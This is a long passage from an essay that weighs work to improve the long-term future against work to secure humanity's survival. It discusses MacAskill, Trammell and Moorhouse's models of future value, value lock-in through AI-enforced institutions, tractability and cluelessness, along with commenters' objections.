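The penalty is also smaller if the level of risk depends less on how well the world is governed. West said that much of his estimate of the danger depends on how hard alignment is and how suddenly AI improves, neither of which has much to do with whether the future would go well. If the risk were 25% in the badly run state and 15% in the well-run one, the expected F of a saved world would be 7.75%, and the penalty would be 22% rather than 81%. MacAskill replied that we should consider only worlds where our action made the difference. In those worlds, alignment must be possible, yet nobody else had done what was needed, which suggests a "pretty messed up world". His point is fair for work that any competent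 society would have done for itself, but it applies less to research that was difficult, since a well-run world could also be short of good ideas.

Another objection is that the causes of risk might also cause flourishing. Larks, another commenter, gave the example of competition, which pushes companies to build AI recklessly but has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single all-powerful authority might be safer but worse. MacAskill agreed about the history but doubted that we can infer much about the future from it. He argued that competition has been beneficial partly because it speeds up science and growth, which will no longer distinguish a good society from a bad one once AI has made the major discoveries. He said he was torn over whether to favour centralised power.

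MacAskill and Trammell give a counterexample of their own. We don't know how much an ideally efficient AI system could do with a given amount of computation. If it could do a great deal, AI will probably become dangerous more quickly, but the best use of a galaxy's resources will also produce more value. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save worlds with more at stake. On balance, they find the argument from badly-run worlds stronger, but they call the matter debatable.

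Better-futures work seems to face no comparable penalty. Even if it raised F only in the example's badly run state, it would lose less than a quarter of its value, because that state has a 62% chance of surviving, against 80% on average.

The argument is more useful for choosing among survival projects than for discounting all of them. Trammell observed that work on widening people's moral concern reduces the risk of war only if it makes people more compassionate, so the worlds where it prevents war tend to be good ones. But it is often unclear how to classify a project. When a commenter noted that nuclear war could start by accident, Trammell conceded that preventing such a war might not be so different from deflecting asteroids. Lukas Gloor, who often uses this style of reasoning to compare longtermist projects, wrote that he was not sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion. Reducing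 the estimated value of work against AI takeover by about a fifth seems easier to defend than dividing it by five.

MacAskill and Trammell also raise the possibility that worlds at high risk of extinction may be prone to threats and enormous suffering, so the expected value of a world that we save could be negative even if the average future is good. JackM argued that this makes improving the future a safer bet than securing survival. He is right in principle, because a better future is better by definition, but individual projects are less safe. West's example was giving rights to digital minds, which might protect them from abuse but could also leave humans hopelessly outnumbered and out of power.

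### Why better-futures work might stay neglected

People already have strong selfish reasons to avoid extinction. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death. On that basis, MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect spending to rise as the dangers become obvious. Hardly anyone has a similar personal stake in whether people thousands of years from now use distant galaxies well.

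A poor future is also harder to notice than a catastrophe. Medieval Europeans told stories about Cockaigne, a land of endless food, sex and youth, and MacAskill thinks a medieval peasant might mistake a rich country today for it. Yet we can see how far our societies are from perfect. Our descendants might likewise live in what we would call utopia and miss most of what was possible, without complaining, because they wouldn't know what was missing.

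Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that self-interest would protect us. He argued that people neglect dangers that require foresight all the time, and that they spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which will kill most of them. MacAskill replied that people mind dying in the next ten years far more than dying eventually, and almost never knowingly take a 5% chance of dying. David Mathers pointed out that AI companies face a collective problem, because a company that holds back can't stop its rivals. He added that a leader who badly wants to control superintelligence might accept a high chance of death to get it.

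AI safety funding is on course to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, as MacAskill and Trammell would predict. But $1.8 billion is less than 0.2% of the trillion dollars that Americans would supposedly pay to avoid a much smaller risk than many experts expect. Shah is therefore right that wanting to survive does not reliably lead people to spend money on it.

A donor can establish current neglect more easily than future neglect. If better-futures work receives 2–6% of AI safety money, the rest receives about 16 to 49 times as much. That is within MacAskill and Trammell's guess of 10 to 100 times, although theirs also covers people's time and funding outside AI. A large imbalance matters because the first people to study a problem usually find the easiest improvements.

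The argument is weaker for parts of better-futures work that already frighten people. Many people oppose authoritarian government, for example, so MacAskill and Trammell suggest looking for neglected problems within such fields, such as the risk that a small group uses AI to carry out a military coup. The argument may also be weaker for work that can wait. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant accepted that being able to wait weakens the case for acting now, but only if the problem will attract enough attention later, which subtle moral errors may never do.

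### Where the model can mislead

The first difficulty is that S and F are unlikely to be independent. In the example with well-run and badly-run states, the expected value of the future is 0.0962. Eliminating all risk would raise it only to 0.10, because most of the worlds that catastrophe destroys would have been poor ones. Perfecting every surviving future would raise it to 0.80. The second gain is about 185 times the first, but the formula gives a ratio of only 29 when S is 0.8 and F is 12%, the average value of surviving worlds. If dangerous worlds were instead the more promising ones, as Larks suspects, the formula would overstate the ratio.

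A single project can also change both S and F, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose a world authority would raise S from 80% to 85% by policing dangerous AI, but lower F from 10% to 9% by suppressing new moral ideas. The value of the future would fall from 0.08 to 0.0765. A donor who considered only survival would fund the authority and make the future worse. A donor who considered only F could make the opposite mistake, since a project that makes the future freer could also make it more dangerous.

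The scale depends on the best feasible future, defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, and few people have useful opinions about the best ten-thousandth of possible futures. If you came to believe that this future would be twice as good as you had thought, and your other beliefs stayed the same, F would fall from 10% to 5% and the ratio between the two problems would rise from 36 to 76. But the value of a percentage point of survival probability and the rise in F from any given improvement would both halve, so the choice between grants would stay the same.

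Donors can avoid this problem by comparing grants without a ceiling. If S is 80%, raising it by one percentage point does as much good as making the average surviving future 1.25% better, whatever the best feasible future is worth. F still matters indirectly, because a 1.25% improvement is probably easier to achieve in a future that falls far short of the best feasible one.

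## If humanity survives, how good should we expect the future to be?

MacAskill's case for better-futures work depends on F, the expected value of the future if we survive, being low. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put F below 1%. He later raised his estimate to around 10% because of arguments that people's values might converge or that groups might trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after examining those arguments more closely.

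A future is worth 10% if you would value it the same as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would surely keep a very good future rather than gamble at those odds, so a low F is hard to believe at first. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that we should turn down many guaranteed futures that would strike us as wonderful in favor of a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction.

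### How a wonderful world could miss most of the value

They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Someone with ordinary liberal values might think this is about as good as a future can get.

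A future that seems good could still have a serious flaw. If adding happy lives makes the world better, a hundred billion people is a tiny population, because a civilisation that filled a galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than one that stayed in our solar system. If wellbeing consists only of pleasant experience, lives of striving and achievement waste resources that could have produced far more bliss. But if wellbeing also requires knowledge and friendship, a future full of blissful machines would lack almost everything of value. These theories of wellbeing have similar practical implications today, since money, education and health help people under any of them, but a civilisation that can design new minds would have to choose between them.

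Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that severe moral errors have been normal. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals cruelly, and it often wasn't obvious, even to the victims, that this was wrong. They think the suffering of farmed animals today may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

### Value as a product

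A single flaw could remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. For example, if six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.021.

In a toy model by Moorhouse and MacAskill, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 0.5^5, or about 0.031. For this example, they define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48. Their usual definition is the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64. Under the usual definition, F is 0.031 divided by 0.64, or about 5%, which is at the bottom of MacAskill's range, and only about one future in 160 is at least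 half as good as the best feasible one.

The match with MacAskill's estimate is little evidence that the estimate is right, because small changes to the model give very different answers. The table shows the results for four other versions of the model.

| How the factors combine | Average future | Best feasible future | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent factors, multiplied | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% |
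| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Ten independent factors, multiplied | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |
| Five factors that always have the same value, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 17% |
| Five independent factors, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 55% |

The real factors are probably not independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well is also more likely to get other moral questions right. That raises F towards its value in the fourth row. Whether the factors multiply at all matters even more. In support of multiplying, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone whose life is going perfectly except for chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing closer to the median person's than to the luckiest person's. That seems right, but the median person's life is not close to worthless, so the comparison supports something between the second row and the last.

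### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one on that view, and fussy if only a narrow range do. A mostly-great future is one worth at least half as much as the best feasible future. More precisely, then, a view is fussy if a mostly-great future would be very unlikely (below 1%, say) given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are.

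The simplest fussy views are linear, which means that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. We could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming that nobody else put the other galaxies to good use. Even if we filled every reachable galaxy with pleasant lives, we could still miss most of the value, because the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary ones.

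Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people will find this absurd. One way to avoid it is to cap value at a level that a common-sense utopia nearly reaches. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views that cap value are fussy too.

Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe probably contains so many alien civilisations that nothing we do could change its total value by much. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice the view behaves like a linear one.

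If the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the value of a future depends on how the view combines good and bad things. It might count them separately, with a limit on each. If one star's worth of good things gets halfway to the upper limit, then one star's worth of bad things gets halfway to the lower limit. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so a civilisation that used them all would lose half the achievable value if one part in 10²² went to bad things.

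The alternative is to subtract the bad things from the good ones before applying the ceiling. This does make a view easygoing, because a future could contain a lot of suffering and still come near the top. But if a future contained a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, it would be no better than extinction on this view, yet adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would make it mostly great. And if there is no floor on how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible future can easily outweigh a large chance of a great one, so extinction may be preferable on this view.

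These are good objections, but the 0.001% gamble is also a good objection to linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside views on which some futures can't be compared. One could reasonably keep, say, a third of one's confidence in easygoing views. If F is 80% on those and 10% on the rest, the average is 33%, and solving flourishing would do 8 times as much good as solving survival, rather than 36 times.

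That average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call an arbitrary choice. To show how much it matters, they compare two options:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Riskier option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

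If the stakes are equal in this sense, the riskier option is far worse than extinction, because on one of the views they include, dystopia is thousands of times worse than a great future is good. If they instead build a common scale from outcomes on which pairs of views seem to agree, the riskier option is much better than the safer one. A third method, which gives each view's values the same statistical spread, makes the two options almost equal. On the two methods they find most plausible, more is at stake on unbounded views, so fussy views should have more influence than the simple average gives them. But they call the subject "very thorny", and a donor shouldn't put much weight on a conclusion that changes with the choice of scale.

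### Will people converge on the right values?

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In the next essay of the series, *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will aim at a near-best future. This could happen if most people with power come to hold the right values and act on them, or if only some do and they trade with everyone else.

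A surprising number of people who read drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay expected people's moral views to converge, and even thought a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful. Nearly everyone today agrees that health and wealth are good, but largely because they help with almost any aim, so that agreement may not last once people have all the health and wealth they can use. Past moral progress isn't very reassuring either, because we judge it by modern values, and people would probably see progress wherever history had led. Some of it also happened because mistreated groups protested, but chickens can't protest, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

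Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people would still have to want their advice. Even if you suspected that years of ethical reflection would stop you from putting your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only about 6% of what their combined wealth of $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

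Their main argument is meant to work whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may strike most people as alien, so people might learn them without caring or avoid learning them. If they don't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. The argument is more convincing against exact agreement than against rough agreement, so it gives someone with an easygoing view little reason to worry.

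Even if people's views would eventually converge, they might not get the chance to act on those views. Competition might produce a future that no one chose, false but catchy beliefs might take over, or an early generation might lock in its own choices.

### Trade, and the problem of threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding bargains that people would miss and making contracts impossible to break.

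Trade does much less for two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible, because neither can give up a galaxy without losing as much as the other gains. They might find a use for the galaxies that satisfies both, such as lives that are both blissful and wise, but this is unlikely if each group has a very specific ideal. Trade therefore helps least on linear views, which also have the lowest F without trade.

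People who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate what would happen if 1% of all resources went into carrying out the worst possible threats. The future would lose only two percentage points of its value if good and bad things count equally, but it would be worse than nothing if bad things count a hundred times as much. They doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats, but say they have not studied the problem in depth.

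Concentrated power is another obstacle to trade, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Majority rule could be an obstacle too, if majorities ban things that only minorities value.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, describes a kind of trade that works even when everyone's preferences are linear. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. For example, a million people might each own a galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. Acting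 alone, they would all choose simulations. If they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each person would get a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, and would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

Each person would do better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses, while one that needs only 90% of people gives each of them a reason to leave contributing to the others. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer wanted the good and nobody would ask them to contribute. For these reasons, Forethought currently favours taxation.

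The number of people who share power also matters. In a second example, $100 trillion is available, and people value their own simulations five billion times as much as the common good. A single ruler who owned all of it would spend nothing on the common good. Ten billion people with equal shares would spend $99 trillion on the common good if they could coordinate, and nothing if they couldn't. Fewer than five billion people would spend nothing on it even with perfect coordination. On these assumptions, the best arrangement is to spread power widely under governments that can raise taxes.

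The paper gives some reason to raise F, though not by any particular amount. But people today tend to spend a fixed share of their money on good causes, however much good it would do, and if that continues, coordination won't persuade them to spend more. People might also coordinate on a worthless or harmful goal, such as leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves or punishing wrongdoers excessively. And some people would rather cooperate with a smaller group. A nationalist who values her nation's benefit 100 times as much as the common good would do better to join with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

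A more speculative version of the idea needs no taxes. Someone might fund common goods because her choice is evidence that similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose the same way. This could work even under a dictator, but only if the dictator accepted the decision theory behind this reasoning.

### Is the best feasible future the right thing to measure against?

Measuring futures against the best feasible one can make very good worlds sound worthless. Moorhouse raised this problem himself in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that a future could achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible and still contain real joy, freedom and discovery, and that this could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far.

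His caveat doesn't change the arithmetic, but it shows how much the definitions can differ from ordinary usage. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.01% on an unbounded view. If something this century made such a world permanent, that would count as a failure to survive under MacAskill and Trammell's definition, because the world's value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A donor who would be delighted with that world has a more easygoing view than theirs, and shouldn't use their estimate of F.

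Another commenter, Rafael, agreed that near-best futures are a narrow target but doubted that we should aim at them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small island. Rafael instead pictured society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and thought the priority should be to improve the ship. If we will probably miss the island, steady improvement at least takes us somewhere better. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, whose book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* describes how societies sometimes have to choose between making the best nearby improvement and moving toward the ideal, because the two lie in opposite directions.

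Moorhouse replied that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future, because that might mean giving all power to one group and hoping that it chose well. He sees pursuing great futures as a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value, and he agreed that even those actions may not be right if they are unlikely to succeed. He hopes that the two approaches will mostly recommend the same projects, since concentrating power looks bad under both.

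When they don't, the choice depends on which kind of improvement is easier to make. Suppose that 5% of surviving futures are as good as feasible and the rest are worth 5% as much, so F is just under 10%. Raising the chance of a great future by one percentage point then does exactly as much good as making all the mediocre futures a fifth better. Rafael would be right if the second were easier. MacAskill's own proposal, viatopia, is in any case closer to improving society's general condition than to aiming for a particular ideal future, because it requires only a society that can direct its own course.

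### Futures worse than nothing

F is an average, and some of the futures it includes could be worse than extinction. If F were close to zero, survival work would lose almost all of its value. If F were negative, making survival more likely would do harm.

Strict negative utilitarians, who think that only suffering matters, must regard any future that contains suffering as worse than none. People with less extreme views can reach a similar conclusion if they give suffering enough weight or think terrible futures likely enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from some suffering-focused and environmentalist perspectives, settling other stars might be a catastrophe however people divided them. One participant in the discussion thread argued that future people will be so unlike us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. People who expect a good future can still want to prevent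 s-risks, since doing so would remove the worst possibilities.

MacAskill expects the future to be good on average, even with the extra weight he gives to suffering, which ranges from four to ten times that of comparable goods. But the lower F is, the less suffering it would take to make the future worse than nothing. If the good things in an average future amount to 10% of what is feasible, the future becomes worse than nothing once about 1% of resources produce suffering as extreme as the best experiences are good, with suffering weighted ten times. With suffering weighted four times, it takes about 2.4%. If the good things amounted to 90% of what is feasible, it would take about 8% even at the higher weight. Pessimism about how much good people will achieve therefore makes preventing suffering more urgent. If 1% of resources produced such suffering, halving that share would do as much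 good, at the higher weight, as raising the good things from 10% to 15% of what is feasible. However, MacAskill reports that many people who work on s-risks now consider themselves "clueless" about how to reduce them.

A donor who expected a bad future might still fund some survival work. AI systems that took over could also cause suffering or carry out threats, so preventing takeover could be worthwhile even if preventing extinction were not. The case for letting humanity die out is also weaker if aliens would then settle our part of the universe, since their civilisation might be even more likely than ours to turn out terribly.

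## Can money spent now improve the far future in a way that lasts?

Even if the average surviving future falls far short of the best one, a donor can improve it only if something she pays for today still makes a difference long after everyone now alive has died. MacAskill calls doubt about tractability the strongest argument against his own view, and says it is why he ranks better-futures work alongside survival work rather than above it. The usual doubt is that effects "wash out" because so much else happens over thousands of years that the world ends up much as it would have anyway. Extinction looks like an exception because it is permanent.

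### Improvements that fade and improvements that last

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord plots the value humanity achieves each year against time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If the future lasts τ years and is worth v̄ a year on average, its value is v̄τ. An improvement that raises the value of every year by a proportion g adds g × v̄τ. A 1.25% improvement does as much good as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, but only if the improvement applies to every year humanity has left.

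When an improvement fades, Ord multiplies its effect by a decay curve that starts at 1 and falls over time. The area under the curve is the equivalent number of years at full strength. The table applies this method to a future that lasts a million years, about the lifespan of a typical species, and is equally valuable throughout.

| What happens to a 1.25% improvement | Equivalent years at full strength | Value compared with one percentage point of survival |
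|---|---|---|
| It lasts for the whole million years | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| It stops after 100,000 years | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| It soon fades to a tenth of its strength, then stays there | about 100,000 | 0.1 |
| It halves every 10,000 years | about 14,400 | 0.014 |
| It halves every 100 years | about 144 | 0.00014 |
| It has a 2% chance of lasting and otherwise soon disappears | about 20,000 | 0.02 |

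If humanity lasted a million years, an improvement that halved every century would have to start by making the world almost 90 times as good to match a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. If humanity lasted a billion years, the initial improvement would have to be a thousand times larger still. But an improvement with a 2% chance of being permanent is worth 2% as much as a permanent one, however long the future is. The most important factor is whether some of the effect, or some chance of it, remains at the end. Ord suggests that a change should persist for at least roughly a tenth of humanity's future to count as lasting.

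Ord adds a test that many improvements fail, whether they would have happened anyway. If a campaign ends a cruel practice that would otherwise have ended 50 years later, it has gained 50 years of improvement, even if the practice never returns. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it start earlier. Preventing an existential catastrophe passes the test more easily, because the catastrophe is irreversible by definition. Ord thinks other improvements have the best chance of passing if humanity's values will eventually be locked in, since changing them beforehand could have permanent effects.

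### How AI could make choices permanent

MacAskill answers the wash-out objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He writes that an effect can rival preventing extinction only if it depends on events that could have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. Almost nothing in history has met these conditions. Rulers, he notes, have always died, have never been able to choose their successors' values precisely, and have faced rebellions, foreign enemies and disruptive inventions. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can, to remove many of these limits. History might then settle into a lasting state after a long period of unpredictable change.

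He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. A one-third fall in variance would reduce the standard deviation by only 18%, so most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain at the end of the century.

The mechanism MacAskill describes in most detail is a constitution that AI enforces. A government with no serious rivals that wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government could put that system in charge of the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. It would keep copies of the system in several places in case one was destroyed. Because the enforcing systems would change as they learned, the government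 would reload the original from time to time to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's machines.

Storing copies of software is routine, but no one yet knows how to align an AI system reliably enough to trust it with an army. If humans build very powerful AI and stay in control of it, though, someone will probably have solved much of that problem. Those are the futures that better-futures work tries to improve, so the mechanism is less speculative there than it looks today.

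Values built into AI systems could last even without enforcement. Moral progress may depend on new generations replacing old ones, as the physicist Max Planck suggested scientific progress does. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, so new generations might not bring new values. A dictator would not need secret police if his citizens were designed to be incapable of wanting to rebel. A democracy could also freeze its morality by accident, if each generation designed the next to share its current views. This would extend what developers already do when they try to train values into AI systems. MacAskill also describes much more speculative versions, in which a dictator like Stalin uploads his mind and fills the army with copies of himself, or a believer edits her own brain so that no evidence can change her faith.

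Concentrated power would remove the competition that has toppled past regimes. MacAskill thinks that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, even a small lead could give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. Its leaders could start with temporary control, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Past rulers clearly had the motive. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million. Lasting success is more speculative, since the Soviet Union survived Stalin by only 38 years, and a permanent version would need some of the technologies above. A dictator could also change his mind or give up power, though he would face little pressure to do either.

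The first allocation of space resources could last even if power remained divided. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners can keep it indefinitely. Allocating systems first come, first served would then favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. This is the most speculative of the four mechanisms, because it depends on which weapons will exist once every major technology has been invented. Earlier defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, ended when attackers found ways round them.

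### Lasting until lock-in

If any of these mechanisms is real, a donor's achievement only has to last until lock-in, which might be decades away, rather than for a million years unaided. MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted for about 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long run. He offers this only as a possibility, and such cases are easy to find in hindsight by looking for a constitution that lasted.

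Suppose that a campaign persuades a government to adopt a norm that would not otherwise have existed, and that there is a 30% chance of lock-in happening in 30 years. If the norm has a 1% chance of being reversed each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting that long. Suppose it then has a 10% chance of shaping what gets locked in. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a 2.2% chance of permanence. To do as much good as one percentage point of survival, the norm would have to make a locked-in future about 56% better, for example by raising F from 10% to nearly 16%. Two constitutions could easily differ by that much on a fussy view, but probably not on an easygoing one.

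The 30% and 10% figures are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. If the yearly chance of reversal were 5% rather than 1%, the chance of permanence would fall to 0.6%.

Preventing a bad lock-in is harder to value. A group that stops a coup in 2035 achieves little that lasts if another coup succeeds in 2050. Its work matters in the long run only if the danger eventually passes, just as surviving this century matters less if extinction follows in the next.

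Lock-in would also preserve mistakes. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) examines how AI might permanently change science, cooperation, power, people's ability to reason, and values, and concludes that it is far from clear whether the effects would be good or bad. A donor therefore has to know which outcomes to promote as well as when to act.

### Is the future too complicated to steer?

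During the Effective Altruism Forum's March 2025 debate, David Manheim (2025) argued in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that survival work is much more tractable than improving the value of the future. He wrote that we know roughly where extinction risks come from and have some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them, but that "there is no singular control knob" for the future's value. Nobody has ever guided a complex civilisation over thousands of years. He thinks most attempts to improve the future would help in some plausible scenarios and do harm in others, and that we are unlikely to know which scenarios are more probable.

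Tyler John, another participant, replied that AI could supply the control knob, because if people can build immensely powerful AI systems with stable, well-understood goals, they can predictably determine what happens by choosing those goals. Manheim answered that giving AI systems well-understood goals is alignment, which most people would place closer to preventing existential risk, and that powerful systems with simple goals would almost certainly be disastrous. He is right that the ability to instil goals comes from survival work. But developers who have that ability still have to choose the goals, and that choice could last just as long. John's reply therefore works only if alignment succeeds, and Manheim doubted that John had shown it would.

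Nick Laing preferred to rely on evidence from past reforms. He observed that people who deliberately improved the future mostly did so by changing laws and norms in their own time, as with the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and free HIV treatment. He added that some reforms, such as Obamacare, become very hard to reverse. Manheim mostly agreed but thought Laing overstated the role of protest. Laing's examples leave out reforms that failed or backfired, and none has lasted close to a thousand years. But reforms that last for decades are relevant evidence if lock-in is decades away.

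Manheim's objection also applies to survival work, though less strongly. Manheim cited a review for the known causes of extinction, and Nuño Sempere pointed out that the review describes those causes as historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented. A funder can name engineered pandemics as a threat and still have little idea how much a particular grant reduces that threat.

The case for preventing AI takeover also depends on a judgement about whether human or AI civilisation would be better. MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks we can't predict whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better far future needs a reason to be more confident when comparing human and AI rule. He suspects that most readers will think the AI civilisation would be worse, but points out that this is already a claim about the quality of the future.

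Even preventing human extinction is partly a choice about who shapes the future, because another species or aliens might take our place if we died out. If each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, and would build a civilisation as good as ours, then preventing our extinction is worth only a quarter of what it would be if nobody replaced us.

Manheim still has the stronger argument about means. A funder who wants to prevent a pandemic knows what success would look like and can reject projects that don't contribute to it, which is much harder to do when the goal is better values in a thousand years.

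### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that we can tell whether any action makes the far future better or worse. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2020) argues that many of the priority rankings effective altruists hold conflict with the maximality rule, a plausible principle for acting under deep uncertainty. The rule permits an option unless some alternative does better on every reasonable way of assigning probabilities. If the indirect effects of our actions are enormous and inscrutable, almost no option does better than another on every such assignment.

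In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, bases a version of the argument on "unawareness". This means that we haven't thought of many of the possible consequences of our actions and can describe the others only vaguely. He argues that to prefer one action to another for impartial reasons, we need grounds to expect its total consequences to be better. He also argues that we lack such grounds if our understanding is vague enough, and that our understanding of consequences across the cosmos is that vague.

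Suppose a grant might change F by anything from −0.001 to +0.002 percentage points, depending on how we fill in details about which we have no evidence. A conventional analyst would pick a best guess within the range, probably a positive one, and make the grant. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that any best guess would be arbitrary, so we aren't justified on impartial grounds in judging the grant better than keeping the money, worse, or equally good. He also rejects the common suggestion that unknown effects cancel out. Discovering one new consideration should change our view of those still undiscovered, so we have no reason to expect an exact balance.

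One reply is that arbitrariness is uncomfortable but harmless. In the comments on a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, the user Arepo argued that every probability estimate is arbitrary at some level, and that best guesses work well in short-term decisions. DiGiovanni answered that asking "what else could we do?" gives us no positive reason to trust our guesses. He accepts best guesses in ordinary decisions because there we understand the mechanisms and have a record of success. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), an entry in the contest, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too vague to support a best guess. This objection makes it hard to dismiss judgements about the next 30 years, but it doesn't show that judgements about the next million years are any good.

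Macroscopic, one of the larger potential funders of better-futures work, paid for the contest. It offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, and said that entries could in principle influence its funding priorities. The contest received 76 essays, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not award the large prize.

Cluelessness may also weaken the case for preventing extinction. In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), Jim Buhler argued that the case for reducing existential risk and the case for improving humanity's trajectory both depend on judgement calls that may be unreliable. DiGiovanni reaches the same conclusion about an AI safety project, which does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others.

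Survival work is riskier in one respect, because raising S does harm if F is negative, whereas raising F certainly does good. If F could be anything from −5% to 15%, one more percentage point of survival could change the value of the future by anything from −0.0005 to +0.0015. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that strong ignorance about whether the future is good or bad on balance can make reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

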